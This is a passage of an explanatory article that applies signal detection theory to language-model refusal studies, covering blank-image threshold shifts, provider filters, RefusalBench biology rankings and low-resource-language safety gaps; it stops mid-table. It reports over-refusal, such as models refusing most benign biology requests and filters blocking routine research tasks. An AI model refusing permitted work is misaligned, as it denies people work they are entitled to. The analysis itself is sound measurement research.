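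A higher threshold would have lowered both rates, even if the two distributions had unequal variance. For H to fall to 23.8% with d' unchanged, F would have had to drop to 0.7%, or about 9 of the 1,319 harmless requests, but Pixtral refused about 55. The larger change in Pixtral is therefore lost discrimination. Lowering the threshold to bring H back to 48.2% would raise F to about 14%, four times its level with text alone.

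Pixtral had the largest change in d' of any setting. Zhang and colleagues found that the blank image lowered discrimination (d') in 8 of the 22 settings, raised it in 3 and made no clear difference in 11. The changes in d' were mostly smaller than those in the threshold, c, averaging 0.22 in size against 0.42.

### Photographs and filler text

The blank image's effect might come from some odd property of a white canvas or from the longer input. To test the first possibility, Zhang and colleagues replaced the canvas with an everyday photograph, the same one for every request. The resulting shifts correlated at 0.97 with those from the blank image. With twenty photographs in rotation, the correlation was 0.93. Some models were exceptions, such as Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, which became much stricter with the blank image (−0.64) but only slightly stricter with the twenty photographs (−0.12).

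The size of the blank image made little difference. A second run tested smaller, larger and multiple blank images in 17 settings, 15 of which had shown a clear threshold shift in the first run. In those 15, all the variants moved the threshold in the same direction as in the first run.

*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in the internal activations of five models, including Pixtral-12B. Harmless images and images designed to get around a model's safety training shifted the model's activations in nearly the same direction. The presence of an image seems to determine much of that direction, whatever the image shows.

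Length is harder to rule out as a cause of the shift. Zhang and colleagues added neutral filler text that took up as much of the model's input as the image did. In 11 of the 15 settings, the filler moved the threshold far less than the image did or moved it the other way. It moved the threshold about as far or further in the other four: Gemma 3 12B, both modes of InternVL3.5-8B, and MiMo-VL-7B with reasoning off. In those four settings, the shift may have little to do with images.

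### Does refusal depend mainly on the text?

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 472 harmful requests and on harmless ones, without an image and with seven kinds of image, including a blank one. They concluded that refusal "depends primarily on the text query, not the image". Haoyu Zhang and colleagues call this conclusion incorrect, citing their own 17 shifts.

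The choice of requests explains part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues kept a harmful request only if at least eight of the ten models refused it as plain text, and they acknowledge that their conclusions apply only to such requests. They also drew the harmless requests from a pool that models almost always answered. H therefore started near 100% and F near zero, where even a sizeable threshold shift barely changes either rate.

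Their published rates still show such shifts. With a blank image, Qwen3-VL-2B's hit rate rose from 85.6% to 95.6% and its false-refusal rate from 6.1% to 15.3%. That lowers c by 0.58, from 0.24 to −0.34, and leaves d' near 2.7. The same model's threshold fell by 0.73 on OR-Bench. By the same calculation, c fell by 0.47 in Gemma 4 31B and by 0.36 in Qwen3-VL-8B, and changed by about 0.2 or less in the other seven models.

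However, Li and colleagues wrote "primarily", and the OR-Bench results are compatible with that. With text alone, d' averages 1.7 across the 22 settings. The difference between a harmful and a harmless request is therefore about four times as large as the average shift from a blank image, even on requests chosen to be hard to tell apart. The text matters more, but the image still matters enough to make a text-only safety test misleading for a model that people use with pictures.

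Li and colleagues also looked for the neurons responsible for refusals. In each model they identified between 48 and 130 neurons that respond to harmful text, and set their activations to the average for harmless requests. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 43 points on average. The few neurons they identified using harmful images had almost no effect on those refusals. This supports the importance of text, but an image could still move the threshold by acting on the neurons that respond to harmful text.

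### Why some models become stricter

Zhang and colleagues do not explain why the direction differs between models, but safety training with images is one possible cause. LLaVA-1.5 Clean has a sister model, Mixed, which was trained on LLaVA's original data plus a set of safety examples called VLGuard (*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, 2024). The blank image made Clean looser and Mixed stricter, lowering Mixed's c from −0.65 to −1.13.

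Ding and colleagues also used VLGuard in their safety training of Qwen2-VL-7B. Most of the dataset's unsafe examples come with a short refusal beginning "I'm sorry", which they suspect teaches models to refuse when an image is present. They did not test the white image on the model before that training, so their comparison can't confirm their suspicion.

Training data can't be the whole explanation, because the same model, InternVL3.5-8B, became stricter with its reasoning mode on and looser with it off.

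### Where the image acts

Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that an image can move the refusal threshold without changing how the model reads the request, by affecting only the later step at which the model decides whether to refuse. These models process input from left to right, so an image placed after the request cannot alter the internal activations at the words of the request. The threshold still moved clearly in 14 of the 19 settings that used this order.

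They also measured the average change that an image makes to Qwen3-VL-8B's activations at the last position before the answer. Adding this change to text-only harmless requests raised refusals from 44 to 65 out of 100, while a random change of the same size had no clear effect. The image itself raised refusals to 81, so the change at this one position accounts for a little over half of the image's effect.

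In three of the five models examined, the blank image also shifted an internal refusal signal before the model began its answer. The signal comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, which reports that language models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it.

None of this settles whether the image changes the model's judgement of harm, and Zhang and colleagues make no claim about that. The last position can draw on both the request and the image, so a judgement of harm could form there too. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether combinations of an image and a request were safe. They traced the verdict through each model's layers and found that the last position carried it from a certain layer onwards.

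Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, argue that images do change the judgement. They found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4, even blank images moved the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones, as if the requests had become safer. A uniform drop in apparent harm would affect refusal rates in the same way as a higher threshold, so it could explain LLaVA-1.5 Clean's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues' tests can't exclude this for LLaVA, because its image comes before the request and can affect how the model processes it. Their ten stricter settings do show that images don't make requests look safer to every model. Measuring harmfulness from the activations, as other researchers have done to compare languages, would be a more direct test.

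## Do language models behave as the theory assumes?

Signal detection theory predicts that an intervention that changes only how willing a model is to refuse will move c and leave d' unchanged. If such an intervention also moves d', a fall in d' does not necessarily mean that the model has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

*Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice* (Kornbrot, 2005) describes how psychologists test the prediction in people. They keep the person and the stimuli the same, change the rewards or how often the signal appears, and check whether discrimination stays constant. It has stayed constant in a very large number of perception and memory experiments, though estimates based on confidence ratings usually vary somewhat.

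### Stating how common the signal is

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a similar test on six small open models, each before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Laubrock kept the texts the same but changed a sentence in the prompt that gave the share of AI texts as either 20% or 80%. A model that uses this information should answer "AI" more readily at 80% but separate the two kinds of text equally well in both conditions.

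There were 72 comparisons, across three collections of texts and two orders of the answer options. The criterion moved in 48 of them, always towards "AI". In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text at either share, so its answers could not show a shift. The average change in c across all 72 was 1.19.

Discrimination was measurable even in those 24, because Laubrock calculated d' from the probabilities that the model assigned to the two answers, not from the answers it gave. On average, d' changed by 0.14, in no consistent direction. The change was statistically clear in 28 of the 72 comparisons, whereas chance alone would produce about four, so d' is not strictly constant. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough in every condition, c changed clearly in all 14 and d' in three, by 0.10 on average.

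The prediction therefore holds approximately, and small differences in d' deserve little weight. For example, Gupta and Tanwisuth's gap of 0.21 between Answer and Evidence prompts is not much larger than the drift Laubrock found when only the stated share changed.

Post-training may add to this drift. Before post-training, the sentence shifted a model's preference by nearly the same amount for every text, which preserves the texts' order and therefore the AUC. After post-training, the shift varied considerably between texts, which can reorder them. The size of the shift also changed. An ideal observer's log-odds for "AI" would rise by 2.77 between the two shares. The models without post-training moved by 6–51% of that amount, much like people, who according to Kornbrot usually adjust in the right direction but too little. Five of the six post-trained models moved by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal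 amount.

### Temperature as a threshold control

Temperature seems a natural way to shift a language model's threshold, because it changes how the model turns its internal scores into word choices without changing the scores. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this on two small assistants, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, and on the Llama base model. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. The signal was a correct answer, and the evidence was the average log-probability the model gave the words of its answer. Before collecting data, Cacioli registered a prediction that temperature would move c and leave the AUC unchanged.

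Both the AUC and c changed with temperature. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, the AUC rose by 0.07 to 0.15, depending on the model and the set of questions. For the base model on one set, it rose from 0.75 to 0.86, while c rose from −2.5 to −1.4 and the share of correct answers fell from 59% to 34%. The model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better at the highest temperature, even though the model had not learned anything.

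Cacioli's explanation is that temperature changes the answer as well as the confidence in it. In a hearing test, the tone is the same however willing the listener is to report it, but here the setting meant to move the threshold also changes what has to be detected. Refusal tests don't have this problem, because a request is harmful or harmless before the model responds. Temperature is still of little use in them, because Cui and colleagues found that it barely changes refusal rates.

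A smaller experiment with system prompts is more worrying. A prompt meant to make the two assistants more conservative moved c by at most 0.11 and lowered discrimination by 0.11 to 0.25. Cacioli suspects that the prompt disrupted the models' processing. Gupta and Tanwisuth's prompts affected c more than d', and their results are the better guide here because they measured refusals, which neither Cacioli's main experiment nor Laubrock's did.

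### When the two distributions differ in spread

Researchers can check the equal-variance assumption by plotting z(H) against z(F) as the threshold moves, a graph called a z-ROC. With equal spreads, moving the threshold by one standard deviation changes both values by 1, so the points lie on a line with a slope of 1. If harmful requests vary more, the same move is a smaller step relative to their spread, and z(H) changes less than z(F). The slope, s, is the standard deviation for harmless requests divided by that for harmful ones:

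z(H) = s·m + s·z(F)

Here m is the distance between the two means, in standard deviations of the harmless distribution. The measure d_a corrects discrimination for the difference in spread:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s·z(F))

The measure d_a is the distance between the means divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations, and it equals d' when s is 1. The AUC is Φ(d_a/√2).

Cacioli found slopes below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, so confidence varied more among correct answers than among incorrect ones. On the larger question set at a temperature of 1, the slopes were 0.57 and 0.63 for the two assistants and 0.78 for the base model. Studies of human recognition memory typically find slopes of about 0.8.

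The exact values are uncertain. Cacioli also fitted the two distributions directly, and for the assistants the ratio of their spreads does not match the slope, which suggests that the distributions are not quite normal. Mistral's figures are the least consistent. Its d_a of 1.86 at the lowest temperature implies an AUC of 0.91, but the measured AUC was 0.62. Cacioli attributes Mistral's unstable d_a to how the analysis grouped the confidence values.

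If the slope is below 1, d' can change even when discrimination ability does not. Suppose the slope s is 0.6 and the means are 3 apart. In the table, only the threshold changes, and it is measured from the harmless mean.

| Threshold | H | F | d' | c | d_a | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 2.3% | 2.6 | 0.7 | 2.18 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 88.5% | 15.9% | 2.2 | −0.1 | 2.18 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 96.4% | 50.0% | 1.8 | −0.9 | 2.18 | 0.94 |

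A researcher who measured only one operating point before a change and one after it could see d' fall from 2.6 to 1.8 and wrongly conclude that the model had become worse at recognising harm. For a slope of s, the false change in d' is 2(1 − s)/(1 + s) times the change in c, which is half the change in c when s is 0.6 and about a fifth when s is 0.8. *Type I error rates and power analyses for single-point sensitivity measures* (2008) reports that false positives of this kind are least common when the measure suits the data.

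The same calculation can be applied to the earlier cases. The last column gives the slope at which a change in threshold alone would explain the change in both rates for each case.

| Model and change | Change in c | Change in d' | Slope needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 Clean, blank image | +0.85 | +0.01 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, Meta's system prompt | −0.64 | −0.26 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, blank image | −0.73 | −0.34 | 0.6 |
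| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | −1.45 | +0.83 | 1.8 |
| Pixtral-12B, blank image | +0.29 | −0.75 | None |

Qwen3-VL-2B's apparent loss of discrimination may not be real, because a slope of 0.6 would explain it and is within the range that Cacioli measured, though on a different task. Mistral's gain is harder to dismiss, because that would require apparent harm to vary almost twice as much among the harmless requests as among the harmful ones. No slope can explain Pixtral's result, since its two rates moved in opposite directions. Testing any of these slopes would require a third operating point, because a line fits any two points.

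### A mistaken accuracy effect in human reasoning

Psychologists who study logical reasoning have faced the same problem. In a typical experiment, people judge whether believable and unbelievable conclusions follow from two premises. For example, "All roses are flowers" does not follow from the premises that all flowers have petals and all roses have petals, but many people accept it because they know it is true. The figures below come from an experiment by Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit (2010), as reported in Rotello and Heit's *The neural correlates of belief bias* (2014). d' and c are calculated from the two rates.

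| Conclusion | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | Difference | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 86% | 61% | 25 points | 0.80 | −0.68 |
| Unbelievable | 68% | 32% | 36 points | 0.94 | 0 |

People's acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments differ more when the conclusions are unbelievable. For nearly three decades, most researchers took this as evidence that people reason better about unbelievable conclusions, and built theories to explain why. Dube and colleagues also asked for confidence ratings on a six-point scale. Each boundary between two ratings acts as a threshold, so the scale yields five operating points instead of one. The points for believable and unbelievable conclusions fell on a single ROC curve. People were equally good at judging both kinds of argument and were only more willing to accept believable conclusions.

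In *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) used 22 studies with 993 participants to test whether belief affects discrimination. Average discrimination was almost the same for believable and unbelievable conclusions (d_a of 0.62 and 0.67), but they report an effect in some people, depending on their reasoning ability. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, participants chose which of two arguments was valid. Belief had no effect when both arguments were fully visible, but participants judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately when they could see only one set of premises at a time.

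Trippas and colleagues also found that the spreads for valid and invalid arguments were close to equal, contrary to what Dube and colleagues had reported. Pooling people or items that differ can make equal spreads look unequal. Suppose every distribution has a standard deviation of 1, but half the valid arguments are easy, with a mean 3 above that of the invalid ones, and half are hard, with a mean 1 above it. A researcher who pools the valid arguments will estimate a standard deviation of 1.32 for them, which corresponds to a slope of 0.76, and collecting more data of the same kind won't remove the error.

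A set of harmful requests that mixes blatant and subtle ones could produce a slope below 1 in the same way. Pooling responses made at different thresholds causes another error, an underestimate of d'. Trippas and colleagues give the example of two people who both have a d' of 1, one with hit and false-alarm rates of 31% and 7% and the other with rates of 84% and 50%. Averaging their rates gives a d' of only 0.76. Pooling would also underestimate d' for a model whose threshold differs between topics, as Mistral's did between the groups it was asked to discriminate against.

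### Scores that depend on the requests

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) shows how strongly d' depends on the choice of requests. Four models predicted whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, in several wordings, and then received the same request in a fresh conversation. The signal was the model's own later refusal, so d' measures how well a model predicts its behaviour, not how well it recognises harm.

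| Model | d' | c | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 0.33 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 0.18 | 88.9% |

Llama made the most mistakes despite having the second-highest d', because it predicted refusal far too often. Across models, d' was 0.5 to 2.1 for requests near the boundary, which a model refused in some trials and answered in others, and 1.5 to 2.8 for requests that a model nearly always refused or nearly always answered.

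Both ranges lie mostly below the overall scores of 2.4 to 3.5. This can happen because the overall d' is not an average of the group scores. It includes the easy contrast between requests a model almost always refuses and requests it almost never refuses, while each smaller group leaves out most of that contrast.

The measured threshold, c, depends on the requests too, because it is measured from the midpoint between the average apparent harm of the harmless requests and that of the harmful ones. For example, a model might refuse every request with an apparent harm above 1.5. On a test whose harmless requests average 0 and whose harmful ones average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, it has H = 93% and F = 7%, so d' is 3 and c is 0. If the harmless requests average 1.5 instead, F rises to 50%, d' falls to 1.5 and c falls to −0.75. The model now appears both less discriminating and more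 inclined to refuse, although it hasn't changed.

Qwen3-VL-2B shows a similar gap in practice. When given only text, its d' was about 1.2 higher on Li and colleagues' requests than on OR-Bench, and its c was about 0.8 higher. The difference in c was as large as the shift that a blank image caused on OR-Bench.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, conclude that thresholds from different benchmarks have no common zero point, so researchers can't compare them directly. They built a test, FlipAct, whose zero point is the same for every model. Each question describes a physical situation and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise. A rule calculates how much the tool would improve the situation, with zero meaning no improvement.

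Among 18 models, discrimination on FlipAct predicted discrimination on three of four other benchmarks about when to act. The FlipAct threshold predicted the threshold, c, on those benchmarks much less well. The correlation was near zero on three of them and 0.51 on the fourth, where it depended on three models. Thresholds on different benchmarks are still somewhat related, since deliberately moving a model's threshold on FlipAct moved its threshold on other benchmarks in the same direction.

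A measured threshold can also reflect a preference for a particular word. Dong and colleagues reversed some questions, asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant acting. In four of the 16 models tested this way, most of the apparent reluctance to act was a preference for answering "no". No rule can calculate the harm in a request the way FlipAct's rule calculates the benefit of a tool, so refusal studies are safest when they compare c across conditions using the same requests.

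### Designing a refusal study

Those requests should also be matched. FlipAct groups its questions in fours, for example asking about a humidifier and a dehumidifier, each in a very dry and a very wet room. Each tool is right once and wrong once, so a model can't do well by judging the tool alone. XSTest similarly pairs harmful and harmless requests to test refusals. A study of languages or social groups would need both requests in each pair for every language or group.

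The study also needs at least three operating points per condition, to check the slope and calculate d_a. With people, researchers can get these points by giving instructions that encourage or discourage a "yes" or by asking for confidence ratings. The two methods produce similar curves in tests of memory for lists (Mickes et al., 2017). For a language model, graded system prompts could serve as the instructions. Where the model's word probabilities are available, its probability of refusing could replace the confidence rating.

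Finally, researchers should send each request several times and in several wordings. GPT-5.2 behaved consistently across paraphrases for only 75% of Gondil's requests, compared with 87–89% for the two Claude models. With repeated trials, researchers can estimate a refusal rate for each request and use an analysis like that of Trippas and colleagues, who modelled differences between items and between people instead of pooling them. But repeated trials don't replace new requests. Laubrock kept texts derived from the same original together when calculating confidence intervals, and a refusal study should do the same with the wordings of each request.

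## Ranking frontier models on biology requests

Biologists have begun using language models to run multi-step research software, where one refusal can stop the whole job. To find out which models suit this work, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) ranked 19 models in *RefusalBench* by how well their refusals separate risky biology requests from ordinary ones. They matched the requests and repeated each one, but their ranking uses only one operating point per model.

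### Three tiers and fifteen dangerous requests

The benchmark has 47 groups of three requests. The requests in a group share the same task but differ in the biological risk of their subject. The benign tier has subjects with no biosecurity flag, the borderline tier has subjects that official lists class as risky, and the dual-use tier has the riskiest subjects. In May 2026, each model received all 141 requests five times under the same neutral system prompt. It also received 15 openly dangerous requests that any well-aligned model should refuse.

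Three judge models labelled each answer to the 141 requests, and the majority label counted. No judge assessed a model from its own company. The labels were full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal (such as answering a narrower question), direct refusal and no usable response. The published refusal rates combine direct and indirect refusals. All three judges disagreed on 2% of answers, nearly always about the kind of refusal.

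Weidener and colleagues ranked the models by Youden's J, a measure from medical testing:

J = H − F

Here, H is the refusal rate on the dual-use tier and F is the refusal rate on the benign tier. A model that refuses every dual-use request and no benign one has a J of 1, and a model that refuses both kinds at the same rate has a J of 0.

J is a better guide than the refusal rate to how well a model distinguishes dual-use requests from benign ones. Grok 4.20, from xAI, had the highest J (0.787) but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Kimi K2.6, from Moonshot AI, refused the most requests (94.6%), but its J was 0.038 because it refused almost as many benign requests as dual-use ones.

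It is less clear that a model should refuse the dual-use requests, since they still have a legitimate research purpose. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show which of these refusals are justified. They therefore also calculated J using the 15 dangerous requests instead of the dual-use ones, and several models changed rank. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from eighth to second because it refused 96% of the dangerous requests but only 17% of the dual-use ones.

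By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini fell from 0.379 to 0.064. It refused 42% of the dual-use requests but only 11% of the dangerous ones, which is hard to explain as a policy. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because a phrase-matching program, not the judges, scored the responses to dangerous requests. About a third of the model's dual-use refusals were indirect, and phrase matching can easily miss indirect refusals.

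### J changes when only the threshold moves

J has the defect that Stanislaw and Todorov pointed out in H − F. The table holds d' at 2.75, Grok's value in RefusalBench, and varies only the threshold.

| c | H | F | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 81% | 3% | 0.78 |
| −0.93 | 99% | 33% | 0.66 |
| −2.10 | over 99.9% | 77% | 0.23 |

The first row is close to Grok's actual result. The other two are close to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (H = 100%, F = 32.9%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (H = 100%, F = 76.6%). All three models could therefore have about the same discrimination and differ mainly in their thresholds, even though their J values run from 0.79 to 0.23.

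The next table converts the published rates of six models to d' and c, with the log-linear correction.

| Model | H | F | J | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.79 | 2.75 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 32.9% | 0.67 | 3.30 | −1.21 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 42.1% | 4.3% | 0.38 | 1.50 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.7% | 57.9% | 0.30 | 0.95 | −0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 76.6% | 0.23 | 2.14 | −1.79 |
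| Kimi K2.6 | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.04 | 0.30 | −1.51 |

Ranking the models by d' changes the order, with Opus 4.5 overtaking Grok and Opus 4.7 moving from fifth to third. But the new order is uncertain, because both Claude models refused every dual-use request and their d' therefore depends on the correction. Their true d' could be much higher, but it could also be lower. At the bottom of the 95% confidence interval for H (98.4%), d' would be 2.6 for Opus 4.5 and 1.4 for Opus 4.7. That interval is too narrow, since it treats five answers to the same request as independent. Counting only one answer per request, which leaves 47 instead of 235, would put the lower limits for d' at about 1.9 and 0.7.

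Unequal variance adds more doubt, because these thresholds differ by up to 2.7. If apparent harm varies more among dual-use requests than among benign ones, d' understates the discrimination ability of the models with the lowest thresholds, including Claude.

The contrast between Opus 4.7 and Kimi is better supported. Both refused over 90% of all requests and had a low J. But Kimi answered some dual-use requests while refusing nearly all the benign ones, so changing its threshold would not help it much. Opus 4.7 answered about a quarter of the benign requests and none of the dual-use ones, so there is room to raise its threshold.

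J is still useful to a biologist choosing between models as sold, because it describes the errors each one makes at its current threshold. A developer deciding what to fix needs d' and c.

### Claude Opus from version 4.5 to 4.8

J fell from 0.671 for Opus 4.5 to 0.234 for Opus 4.7, a drop of 65%. Opus 4.6 was almost identical to 4.5. Weidener and colleagues call the change a regression in calibration, because refusals of benign requests more than doubled while detection of dual-use requests did not improve. Detection could not have improved on this test, since Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use request.

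The calculated d' also fell, from 3.30 to 2.14, but this is not evidence of poorer discrimination. Because H stayed at 100%, any rise in F would lower the calculated d', whatever caused the rise.

Comparing individual requests is more informative. Opus 4.7 refused 23 requests that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, 21 of them benign, and no request changed in the other direction. A lower refusal threshold would produce this pattern. If the model had become worse at ordering requests by risk, a few would probably have gone from refused to answered. However, Opus 4.7 may rate only the benign requests as more harmful than Opus 4.6 did.

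The borderline tier can't settle the question. The Claude models answered some borderline requests, but all of these belonged to a single one of the benchmark's eight task types, so the refusals in this tier are far from normally distributed.

By November 2026, Applied Scientific Intelligence's online leaderboard, *RefusalBench*, had added the newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and MiniMax M3. Claude Opus 4.8 refuses 57% of benign requests and still refuses every dual-use one, so Anthropic has undone about half of the increase.

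Two of the three original judges were no longer available when Applied Scientific Intelligence tested Opus 4.8, so other models replaced them for all three added models. The change could matter for the other two added models, but it probably matters less for Opus 4.8, because most refusals from Anthropic's service are marked as filtered and never reach the judges.

The leaderboard also calculates J from the 15 dangerous requests rather than the dual-use tier, so Grok 4.20's leaderboard J of 0.97 is not comparable with the 0.787 in the paper. Nemotron 3 Ultra is second with 0.93, and MiniMax M3 is tenth with 0.59.

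### Models that help and hedge

Nine of the 18 frontier models refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests but gave partial answers to at least 10% of them. This count excludes Llama 3.3 70B, an older model included as a control. A partial answer does some of the task but leaves out important parts and adds caveats. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial answers to 64% of dual-use requests, and DeepSeek R1 gave them to 36% while refusing none.

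All of these answers count as misses in J. If Gemini's partial answers counted as refusals, its H would rise from 17% to 81%, about the same as Grok's. Its F would also rise if it hedges on benign requests. Across all models, hedged answers (partial compliance and indirect refusals) made up 18.0% of answers in the benign tier and 13.5% in the dual-use tier. So a looser definition of refusal would not necessarily improve the models' measured discrimination.

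The judges gave a safety-related reason for only 32% of the nine models' 540 partial answers to dual-use requests, so most of the hedging was not about safety. Weidener and colleagues have not yet examined how much dangerous help these answers contain. The answers could range from harmless background to a full method with a disclaimer.

### Whose threshold is it?

RefusalBench measures each model together with any filter its provider runs. After allowing for tier and type of task, Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the rest. They attribute this to the access path (the model plus any filtering Anthropic applies) rather than to the model alone.

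One of their reasons is that 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals had the same label, "safety policy". This is weak evidence because the scoring automatically gives that label to any response that a provider's filter blocks.

Their experiment with system prompts is better evidence. They sent 36 of the requests to five models under four alternative prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every borderline and dual-use request under all four, which is what would happen if a filter ignored the system prompt. But a model with a very low refusal threshold would also refuse them all, and the prompts did affect refusals of benign requests. Sonnet's rose from 42% to 62% when the prompt described the user as a qualified researcher.

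Amazon Nova Pro reacted far more strongly. It refused nothing under three of the prompts and 87% of requests under the fourth, which told it to refuse when in doubt. Even if it refused every borderline and dual-use request under that prompt, it must also have refused at least 60% of the benign ones. The prompt lowered Nova's refusal threshold so much that a biologist could not use the model.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* uses the status codes that providers return to distinguish refusals by the filter from refusals by the model. For Claude Opus 5, the filter refused 17.4% of OR-Bench's hard harmless set and 34.6% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, while the model refused 6.2% and 59.7%, respectively. These figures are enough to calculate d' and c separately for the filter and the model. The model's rates below cover only the requests that the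 filter let through.

| Source of refusal | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 34.6% | 17.4% | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Model | 91.3% | 7.5% | 2.80 | 0.04 |
| Both together | 94.3% | 23.6% | 2.30 | −0.43 |

On these requests, the model discriminates far better than the filter, and adding the filter makes the whole system look stricter and less discriminating than the model alone. Results are similar on JailbreakBench, which has its own harmful and harmless requests, with a d' of 0.9 for the filter, 2.9 for the model and 2.7 for the two together.

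The comparison puts the filter at a slight disadvantage because Anthropic builds its classifiers for particular fields, such as biology and cybersecurity. A filter that lets other harmful requests through to the model may be working as intended. Still, retraining Opus 5 to refuse less often would not reduce the over-refusals caused by the filter.

### Filters that react to wording

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) is a second biology test that separates refusals by filters from refusals by models. The test has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a hazard hidden in the attached data. The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Filters caused most of the refusals. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself declined 4%.

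Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, which gives a negative d'. Wintermute and colleagues wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid suspicious words, while the routine tasks are full of them, so a filter that reacts to wording will refuse the routine tasks more often. Changing the filter's threshold would only trade one kind of error for the other. To do better, the system would have to examine the data, which an agent can do only if the filter lets it start the task.

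Refusal rates on the two kinds of task were also correlated across the 16 combinations, at 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that both rates depend on the same surface wording. Differences in threshold could also produce the correlation, as they could for the similar one in OR-Bench.

Some evidence suggests that models can do better than filters here. LatchBio, a company that helped build the test, reports that Grok 4.6 has the best score of any model it has tested, and that this is mainly due to the model rather than input filters. The score is a weighted sum of hazardous tasks refused and routine tasks completed, so, like J, it can change with the threshold alone.

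Anthropic sometimes sets a filter's threshold low on purpose. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and had not yet finished refining the filter. Blocked requests go to the less capable Opus 5, so a tester who counts only refusals could miss the block.

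In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, which cut these biology-related transfers by about 85%. It describes the result as both a boundary that now lets more requests through (a higher threshold) and a classifier that better distinguishes benign requests from dual-use ones (better discrimination). Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it published no hit rate from before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from each.

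## Twenty-three languages and the harmfulness score inside the model

A model may refuse harmful requests less often in another language because its refusal threshold is higher or because translation makes the requests appear less harmful, and refusal rates alone can't show which. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, therefore examined the internal activations of three open models in 23 languages. They conclude that the models usually represent the harmfulness of a request internally but, in languages with little training text, often fail to refuse it.

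### Refusal rates by language

The requests come from PolyRefuse, a dataset that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made for *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* by translating English requests with Google Translate. Aziz and colleagues added nine languages. In each language they tested 572 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The models are Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, all released in 2024.

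Aziz and colleagues grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Ten high-resource languages each make up more than 1% of the archive, seven languages each make up between 0.1% and 1%, and six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each make up less than 0.1%.

The average hit rate is 87.9% in the high-resource languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the low-resource languages. The false-refusal rate averages 9.8% in the low-resource languages, about nine times the high-resource average of 1.1%. Aziz and colleagues describe the 9.8% rate as low, but a change of that size near zero has a large effect on d'.

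Aziz and colleagues did not calculate d' or c. Applying the formulas to their published rates gives these values, averaged over the languages in each group.

| Model | d', high-resource | d', low-resource | c, high-resource | c, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Gemma | 3.8 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Llama | 3.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

So discrimination, as measured by refusals, falls far more than the threshold rises. In all 18 combinations of the three models and six low-resource languages, the hit rate is lower than in English. In 17 of them, the false-refusal rate is also higher, and a change in threshold alone can't lower one rate while raising the other. The decline starts at different points in different models. In the middle group, the average d' is 2.7 for Qwen but still 3.7 for Gemma.

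The averages hide some very different cases.

| Model and language | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
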